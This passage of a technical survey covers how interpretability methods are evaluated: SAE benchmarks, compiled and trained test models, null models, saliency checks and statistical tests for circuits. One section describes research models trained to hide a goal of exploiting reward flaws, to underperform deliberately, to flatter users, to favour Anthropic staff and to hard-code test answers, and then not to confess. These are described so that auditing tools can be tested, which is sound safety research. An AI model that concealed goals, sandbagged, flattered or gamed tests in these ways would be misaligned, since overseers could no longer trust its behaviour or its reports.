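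A score can also be high because a circuit leaves out parts that reduce performance. GPT-2 Small has heads that lower the score of the right name, so a circuit without them can outperform the full model and have a faithfulness above 100%. *MIB*, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, therefore reports two numbers. One measures how well circuits perform, and the other measures how far they depart from the full model in either direction. Both cover a range of circuit sizes, so a researcher can't pick the size that gives the best result. The benchmark also removes some of the freedom that Miller and colleagues worried about by fixing one kind of ablation for everyone. This makes scores comparable, but the chosen ablation may not suit a particular claim.

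### Better numbers

Researchers found most of the faults in these metrics by using other measurements. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an interpretability score of 0.90 was unimpressive by scoring random dictionaries for comparison, and Miller and colleagues found the problem with faithfulness by measuring it in many ways. Only the tanh episode ended because somebody looked at the features. A researcher who favours metrics can therefore fairly argue that the way to fix a bad metric may be to use a better one.

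Chanin (2026) makes this case in detail in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its metrics. In Chanin's view, a good metric should give the same SAE the same score each time, show improvement as an SAE trains, distinguish between different SAEs, and give higher scores to better SAEs when their true quality is known.

The repeat test needs only one SAE and five runs with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs, each run once, must differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is reliable. This threshold was below 0.01 for the best probing test, which uses 113 datasets. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 items removed, it was 0.083 and the average score was only 0.094, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another before a researcher could trust the ranking.

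Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing an SAE's items for one category harms detection of only that category. Spurious correlation removal, a related test, checks whether removing the items for an irrelevant trait, such as gender, makes a biased classifier better at judging profession. When Chanin removed 500 items, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would suggest that training made them worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand for artificial data with known features, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

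Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests. Matryoshka had come out ahead on five tests in SAEBench, including these two, so part of the evidence for that design is now in doubt. Probing held up better, and its scores generally rose with true quality, but nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on the easiest version even though their true quality varied widely. When the SAEs were variants of one design, only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction.

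Chanin takes this as a reason to build better benchmarks and believes the problem can be solved, mainly with more datasets and more careful statistics. The success of the larger probing test is evidence that this works for noise. But more data can't show that a metric tracks the right property. To test that, Chanin had to use artificial activations, made by adding up 16,384 features whose directions were known because a program had chosen them. Nobody has a list of a language model's features and their directions, and if pluralists are right, there may be no single list. Chanin accepts that a metric could pass every check and still be wrong about real models.

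## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor. Engineers have the chip's complete design, whereas nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. If the methods are good, they should lead a person who knows nothing about the chip towards the explanation in an engineering textbook.

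### A neuroscientist's view of a chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed its circuitry and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors well enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were a behaviour of an animal.

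According to the textbook, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. The methods returned something quite different:

| Method | What it returned | How this compares with the design |
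|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that holds a value between ticks of the clock | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed | They do small general jobs, such as part of an addition |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness |
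| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | A map of influences between regions | Some are right, but in one game the map omits a real influence of the arithmetic store on the registers |
| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction |

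More data wouldn't have helped, because the simulation already gave the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording partly blame the behaviours they studied. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so no experiment isolated a single computation. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated the same sum. Jonas and Kording also think better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

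Jonas and Kording acknowledge the objection that brains differ from chips. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and evolution produced them without a designer. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic, has one kind of component, and lets an experimenter change anything in it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

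For neural networks the objection has more force. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory, so nobody could have found them by studying the transistors alone. A network's learned procedure, however, is in its weights. Interpretability researchers can also choose inputs that isolate one task and paste in values from another input, whereas Jonas and Kording could only force a transistor to stay on. So the study provides little evidence about how often interchange interventions mislead people, but it does show that a method can find real, detailed structure in a system without showing how the system works.

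### Compiling a program into a transformer

A transformer with a known program would be a fairer test than a chip. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. This gives researchers the source code they lack when they reverse engineer a trained network.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position in the text separately, and the compiler turns these into MLP blocks. Others average the values at selected positions, and these become attention. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. On the text "xacx", it first marks each x with a 1, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

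To compile this, Tracr lists the values that each variable can take, translates each operation into a ready-made block of weights, and arranges the blocks in layers. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the running total that passes between layers. Of the finished model's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. Researchers can test an interpretability tool meant to find a model's variables by checking whether it finds these.

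Compiled models are very different from trained ones, however. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, so testing a tool on them doesn't show whether it can handle superposition. Lindner and colleagues advise treating such a test as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the variables into fewer dimensions. They trained one matrix to do this, kept all the other weights fixed, and penalised differences from the original model in both the final output and the output of each layer. The program that counts x's worked as well as before with six dimensions. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

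The difference came from one variable. For each number in the list, the program counts how many others are smaller, and that count is the number's place in the sorted list. For 3, 1, 2 the places are 2, 0 and 1, counting from zero. The compiled model has a separate slot for each possible place, whereas the compressed model seems to store the place as a single quantity. If nothing else changed, "count, then move" still describes the compressed model correctly, but the compiler's labels for its internal values are wrong. Compression is only a mild step towards realism, yet it made the known answer unreliable at this finer level of detail.

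### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 86 small, ordinary transformers, each trained to implement a circuit chosen in advance. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program. The last uses a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification, the task about Juana, Kristi and the mango.

The training uses interchange interventions as an objective instead of a test. The researchers first choose which part of the transformer will represent each variable in the circuit. They then make the same swap in the transformer and the circuit, compare the outputs, and adjust the transformer's weights to reduce the difference.

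Training on swaps of the assigned parts doesn't by itself keep the computation inside them. Suppose a network should output $3x + 2$, and the assigned part computes that. Of two other parts, one could add $x$ to the output and the other subtract it. These contributions cancel when only the assigned part is swapped, so the network passes, but swapping either of the other parts alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap values in parts outside the circuit and penalise any effect. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on separate validation data.

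Gupta and colleagues then checked the result with other kinds of ablation. When they replaced parts with their average activations, only parts in the circuit affected the output. When they replaced parts with zeros, some parts outside the circuit also affected it. One reason may be that a part outside the circuit can contribute a constant. If it always outputs 0.7, swaps and averages leave the 0.7 in place, but a zero removes it. They accept that the circuits may be "not entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider ablation with zeros unreliable.

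To be scored, a method for finding circuits rates every connection in a model by importance. Its score is the chance that it rates a random connection from the known circuit above a random one from outside the circuit. Perfect ratings score 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the 16 main models, a method called ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to remove. Earlier comparisons, partly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each intervention from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Its basic form did poorly, but a more careful version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

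This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and this could explain why two methods that depend on gradients did badly. They also describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple models won't give faithful results in the most advanced ones. That inference is sound only if the small models are easier in every way that matters, and they may be harder for methods that rely on gradients.

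The known answer may not be the only right one either. Training guarantees that the planted circuit passes the swaps, but other explanations may pass too, as all 159 mappings did in the XOR network. If a method returned another explanation that passed equally well, the benchmark would count it as an error.

### Activations with chosen features

For sparse autoencoders, a researcher can do without the network altogether. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with a random direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions:

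$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b.$$

Most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero, and about 34 features are active at once. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words. Some tend to occur together. Many form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together.

The generator records which features were active, so the benchmark can score each item in an SAE's dictionary as a detector of the feature it matches best. Suppose an item is active on 100 examples, 80 of which contain the feature, and the feature occurs in 160 examples in all. The item's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The benchmark combines these into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.62 here.

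The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the most common features, so the information was present. Another design, matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but was poor at recovering features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of features got worse, because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

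The SAEs fell short in this test even though every feature is a direction by construction. Nonlinear features therefore can't explain the failure here, though people often use them to excuse the failures of SAEs on language models. The SAEs had dictionaries of only 4,096 items, which makes them more likely to merge features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic because they assume that a language model has more true features than an SAE has items.

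The designers also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. They had to guess how many features to include, how strongly to correlate them and how deep to make the family trees, and such choices can change the ranking. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, Matryoshka was among the designs that recovered almost nothing.

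### Scoring ordinary models without a known answer

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach, using four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on tasks such as indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark uses interventions in place of a known answer. Each input has a fixed partner that supplies the values to swap in, and researchers submit their results for scoring on private test data.

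One track asks for circuits. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's connections, the distance between the circuits and the full model is

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

If circuits of every size reproduced 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, the distance would be 0.1, and it would be the same if they all produced 110%. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model in the style of InterpBench to follow a known circuit for the task with the two names. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of test on the same methods:

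| Method | Distance from the full model in GPT-2 (0 is best) | Score against the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every connection by intervention | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Careful gradient estimate (EAP with integrated gradients on activations) | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Basic gradient estimate (EAP), swapped values | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Basic gradient estimate (EAP), average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random ratings | 0.75 | 0.44 |

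Testing every connection, the method that came first on GPT-2, did worse than random ratings on the model with a known circuit. Using averages made the basic estimate much worse by one test and slightly better by the other. The two sets of scores come from different models, so the tests themselves may not be the cause of the disagreement. Testing every connection is slow, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it. It also did badly on another ordinary model, with a distance of 0.49. Still, a low distance on one model is evidently weak evidence that a method finds true circuits in general.

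The basic gradient estimate did poorly on InterpBench's main models but fairly well on this planted circuit. A method can therefore perform differently on two tests with known answers, even when the tests were built with almost the same technique.

In the other track, researchers try to locate a variable from an algorithm that the benchmark's designers have proposed, and they are scored by interchange-intervention accuracy. For addition, the variable is the carry. When a model computes 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so it should carry a one. If researchers replace that carry with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

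Distributed alignment search, which learns directions using the proposed algorithm, did best overall. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than plain neurons. In multiple-choice questions, researchers could usually find a variable for the position of the right answer, with 91% to 100% accuracy in the best layer. They had less success finding a variable for the carried one in addition problems, where the best result was 65% in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma.

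The low score for carrying has at least two possible explanations, both of which Mueller and colleagues mention. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't find. Knowing which algorithm the models use would settle the question, but here it is unknown, and a method can score badly because the designers proposed the wrong one.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe other teams' attempts to improve on these results. Three teams entered the circuit track, where combining several methods or discarding connections with unstable effects improved performance. One team entered the variable track with two methods that add non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. In Llama, the best accuracy for locating the country of a city rose from 64% to 79%, but for the carried 1 in addition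 problems it stayed at 65%.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues showed. The simpler of the two new methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which suggests that the gain didn't depend on the extra flexibility. But Arad and colleagues want more controls before anyone concludes that the variables are in the model, and a higher score on this benchmark can't replace those controls.

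### Finding a planted goal

Some tests train a model to have a particular goal or habit but let training determine the mechanism behind it. Investigators then have to work out what the model is disposed to do, which is a higher-level question than which connections it uses.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of this kind, exploiting flaws in how training rewards answers, and to conceal that goal. Four teams investigated the model without being told the goal, and three found it. In another test that year, some models deliberately underperformed, and investigators who could only observe the models' behaviour failed to identify which ones.

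Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expect.

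The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Using every combination of these methods for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

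The agent, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each target and use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It did this 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped on some models but did less well overall. On models trained on documents with the milder suppression, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger suppression, they lowered it by more than three points.

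SAEs gave little benefit on average but helped a lot in one case. The agent failed to detect one model's trained scepticism of AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs. When it could see SAE features about regulation and criticism of governments, it asked the right questions and succeeded in eight runs. With other tools, it succeeded in up to 15 runs on the same model.

The agent sometimes had useful evidence and still missed the right answer. For a model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. So a low success rate can be the agent's fault, and a more capable agent might get more from the same tool.

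A high rate also doesn't show that anyone understands the model's computation, because the agent often identified flattery just by talking to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces inside it, which may make their targets easier to diagnose than a model that developed a bad goal in ordinary training.

### Realism against a known answer

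One of InterpBench's creators suggested to Zach Furman that researchers could make progress by improving such tests until the models were realistic enough. Furman replied that realistic training leaves the learned algorithm uncertain, while forcing a model to use a particular algorithm may make it unrealistic.

These tests tend to trade certainty about a model's algorithm against resemblance to ordinary networks. The algorithm in a Tracr model is known exactly unless the model has been compressed. InterpBench's models keep a known algorithm through training, but with abnormally small gradients. MIB uses ordinary models, and nobody knows whether they have a true algorithm. Auditing games use large models that acquire a planted behaviour through training, but only the behaviour is known, not the algorithm that produces it. Networks that learned arithmetic unaided seem to offer a compromise,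 but specialists still disagree about what some of them learned.

Varying how the test models are built helps with part of the problem. A tool that has the target continue plain text found the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, which are also plain text. On models trained on conversations with the stronger suppression, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made the plain-text tool look far better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that tools should be tested on many kinds of target, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

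The rankings of image classifiers barely changed when researchers tested them on new photographs, which gave researchers a reason to trust the rankings. In interpretability, the rankings of methods have changed with the artificial dataset, the planted circuit and the way a behaviour was hidden. A method that does well across all of these test cases deserves some trust. But people designed all of them, so they may all lack the same property of ordinary models.

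Agreement between tests is better evidence when the tests have different weaknesses. In the artificial data, simple classifiers trained with labels beat every SAE. In MIB's ordinary models, SAE features were no better than neurons at locating a proposed variable. In AuditBench, SAEs rarely helped the agent. The first test has no real network, the second has no known answer and the third doesn't examine mechanism, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. Together they are good evidence that current SAEs are a poor way to locate something a researcher can already specify, but weaker evidence about SAEs as a source of new ideas.

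Some of the agreement between benchmarks is not independent, however, because each is partly used as evidence for the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the realism of their artificial data by showing that it reproduces patterns from SAEBench, including Matryoshka's good results despite poor reconstruction. Chanin then used the same kind of artificial data to judge SAEBench's tests.

Both remedies work better for judging methods than for judging explanations. Many varied tests can show that a method is unreliable, or that it usually finds circuits of a certain kind. A researcher who then applies the method to an ordinary language model still has to show that the particular circuit it finds is right, which tests on planted models cannot establish.

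## What a claim must rule out

Researchers who find a circuit in an ordinary language model have no known correct answer to check it against, but they can still test other explanations for the result. One is that the method would have returned something similar whatever the network had learned. To test this, they can run the same analysis on a *null model*, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. If the analysis finds the mechanism there too, finding it in the trained network is poor evidence that it exists.

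### Saliency maps on random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this check to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network's ReLU neurons, and its maps look much cleaner.

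The team replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did, even when no trained weights were left. Such maps couldn't have helped anyone find a fault in what the classifier had learned. They looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

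Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients over scaled copies of the image, gave a mixed result. In its map of a photograph of a small bird, people could still make out the bird after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, became scrambled almost at once. Someone who looked only at the strength of each pixel's contribution would have missed this.

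Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image of a handwritten zero. If an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

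Later papers criticised the check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may well respond to the digit, and the digit is also the right thing to highlight in the trained network, so the two maps should look alike. They designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. It therefore passed after all, but so did the plain gradient, so the improved check gave no reason to prefer either method.

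Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method can also pass the randomisation check for a bad reason. A method that outputs pure noise scores very well, because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. An accurate map, meanwhile, should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't respond to it either, so the grass should stay blank however much the upper layers are randomised. When they covered parts of images with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the classifier, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed several gradient methods that had done better on the randomisation check.

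A null model is only as good as the argument that it lacks the mechanism. Failing the check is a reason to investigate a method further, but Adebayo and colleagues went too far in treating it as grounds for rejection.

### Four ways to be wrong

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity predicted what the photographs showed, at a statistically significant level. The analysis tested many small volumes of tissue and didn't correct for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 10,000 volumes and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass.

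The salmon gave its name to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper that Méloux and others posted in December 2025 and have since revised. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. Some of the many directions in the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. A correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. The harder cases are effects much larger than chance but no larger than those a random network produces.

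The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on accidents such as the choice of examples or the random seed. The salmon belongs here, and so does a ranking of two sparse autoencoders that reverses when someone reruns the benchmark.
- *Poor fit.* Even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the network badly. Some small recurrent networks store a symbol's place in a sequence as the length of a vector, so a search limited to linear directions will miss it.
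- *Several explanations that fit equally well.* In the network with two internal copies of its input, $A$ and $B$, a circuit with either copy alone gives the right output on every ordinary input.
- *Measuring something other than what is claimed.* A researcher trains a simple classifier to read a property from a network's activations, then reports that the network computes the property. The property may have been in the input all along.

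Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and null models can expose many cases of measuring the wrong thing. More data and tighter error bars don't eliminate the possibility of several equally good explanations, so this is the deepest problem, according to the paper.

### Judging an explanation by the questions it answers

The paper's framework treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers causal questions about it, such as what the output would be if someone forced a neuron to zero. The researcher has to state which questions count and how much ($\mu$), what kinds of explanation are allowed ($\mathcal{E}$), and how to measure a wrong answer ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

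$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's real answer to the question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives.

For the network with two copies, the table below assumes that the input is 0 half the time and that each wrong answer has a loss of 1. The middle column counts only ordinary inputs. In the last column, ordinary inputs have half the weight, and forcing $A$ to 1 and forcing $B$ to 1 each have a quarter.

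| Circuit | Error on ordinary inputs | Error with interventions included |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 0 | 0.125 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The circuit with $A$ alone is wrong only when someone forces $B$ to 1 while the input is 0. This case has a weight of $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{8}$.

Such a table can reveal two of the failures. If even the lowest error is high, the permitted explanations fit poorly. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the questions can't distinguish between them, and according to the paper, the researcher should report all of them. For the XOR network, that would mean reporting 45,543 interpretations.

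Familiar scores are special cases. Interchange-intervention accuracy, for example, is 1 minus this error when the questions are interchange interventions and every wrong output has a loss of 1. The framework lets people choose questions that favour their own explanation, but requires them to state the choice so that readers can object.

### A randomisation test with numbers

In an appendix, the paper repeats an experiment that looked for signs of a "world model" in a language model. A linear model predicts the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations that the place's name produces in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain, so always guessing the average would score about 0.

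The trained model does far better than guessing. But so do its raw embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer does any work. They already score about 0.45. The paper's null models keep these embeddings and randomise all the layers above them. In 100 such models, the score at the last layer drops to about 0.38. The test compares the trained model's score $T_{\text{obs}}$ with the null scores $T^{(b)}$:

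$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}, \qquad B = 100.$$

The trained model's final layers score about 25 standard deviations above the null models' average. No member of a group of 100 can be more than about ten standard deviations above the group's average, so none of the null models matched the trained one, and $\hat p = 1/101$, or about 0.01. The layers do learn something about geography, but they add a modest amount to the information already in the words, less than the comparison with guessing would suggest.

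The same test gave a different result for sentiment in BERT. Classifiers trained on each layer of the real model predicted whether a film review was positive with accuracy well above chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The classifiers used activations averaged over a whole sentence, and random layers probably preserve enough information about which words occurred for a classifier to get most answers right. A task that can't be solved by spotting words would be a better test.

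The paper calls comparison with a random network a low bar. Passing shows that a finding depends on something that training produced, but not that the researcher has described it correctly. Both early accounts of the permutation networks would surely have passed, since each rested on patterns that an untrained network lacks. Researchers can make the comparison harder to pass by randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at one layer, or using a copy from partway through training. Each method rules out a different alternative explanation, so a paper should state which one it used.

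### Testing circuits against their definition

The closest forerunner of this approach is a set of tests for circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, started from what people usually mean by a circuit and derived three strict requirements:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often on the task. The team allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
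- *Independence.* After someone removes the circuit, the remaining model's score on an input should carry no information about the full model's score on it.
- *Minimality.* Every connection in the circuit should matter. To find out what an unimportant connection looks like, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured how little changed when they removed one of the new connections.

They applied these tests to two circuits that Tracr had compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models.

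| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation, small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits failed every test, but they were far from arbitrary, since each matched the full model better than random circuits that kept 90% of the model. But removing about half of the connections in the circuit that handles years, or a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. Both would have passed a comparison with random circuits alone, which would not have revealed these unnecessary connections.

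The tests can miss bad circuits. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each sentence, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half of the sentences and far below it on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show that it fails, so a small experiment makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a bad circuit.

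They also found that removing a circuit can be a misleading test. When they did this by replacing activations with those from a similar sentence, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when they replaced the activations with zeros.

### A precise answer to a chosen question

Researchers often watch a score during an experiment and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't designed for this, because each look is another chance to see a good score by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks.

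In the more efficient version, a separate imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average score, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. The researcher excludes a value once the gambler betting against it has multiplied the original stake by 20. The chance of ever excluding the correct value is at most 5%.

Asiaee tested circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small by pasting their normal activations into a run on an altered sentence and measuring how much of the normal behaviour returned. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, 102 runs were enough to guarantee an average recovery of at least 90%. For a circuit of only three heads, 110 runs were enough for the same guarantee. After 2,000 runs, the two circuits scored 0.972 and 0.964, each plus or minus about 0.005, so their intervals overlapped. The measurement was precise but didn't show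 whether the right circuit has three heads or 13.

Another experiment reduced a layer of 512 neurons in a digit classifier to 256, then swapped some of the remaining neurons' values between images. How often the reduced network agreed with the original depended on the amount of swapping. They gave the same answer 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

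Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating a chosen quantity but leaves open whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest. The estimate can therefore be precise even when the quantity is the wrong one. For example, with a flexible enough alignment map, a random network can reach an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and these methods would put a very narrow interval around that score.

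### Stating assumptions and making predictions

In *Position* (May 2026), which shares its short title with the paper on leaderboards, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu ask researchers to say why their measurements support their conclusions. Economists have to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They think a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the reasoning that supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, test them or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

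For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that swapping activations doesn't switch on a dormant pathway, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. A reviewer with this list could have asked about dormant pathways before Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established a causal claim, and three more partly did so. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it is much weaker evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, not the main text. In that audit, 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the team resolved disagreements.

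Disclosure doesn't detect errors by itself. It tells a critic where to look, and Lin and Liu accept that it could turn into boilerplate.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for a claim. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some result would count against it. It should be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and under small changes. It should also predict what the model will do in new cases. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical translation model choosing a grammatical gender for "doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could stand for either "doctor" or "male". Only one of these readings implies that the model is biased, and a sentence about a female doctor can distinguish them.

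Lee and colleagues assessed the literature on four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and judged that none meets all three criteria. They made no new measurements. They gave probes full marks for reproducibility, but a probe can detect sentiment in one random network after another, so a reproducible result can still be misleading. The prediction criterion is harder to meet by accident, because explanations that fit familiar inputs equally well often make different predictions about unfamiliar ones.

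### Five dimensions at once

The broadest proposal comes from the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who want researchers to assess every method in five ways:

- Do its importance scores match the effects of real interventions?
- How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for?
- Does the finding survive a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased input?
- Are the parts necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it?
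- Do people who have the explanation predict or repair the model better than people who don't?

If $M$ is the model's performance on the behaviour and $S$ is the set of parts, two of the causal measures are

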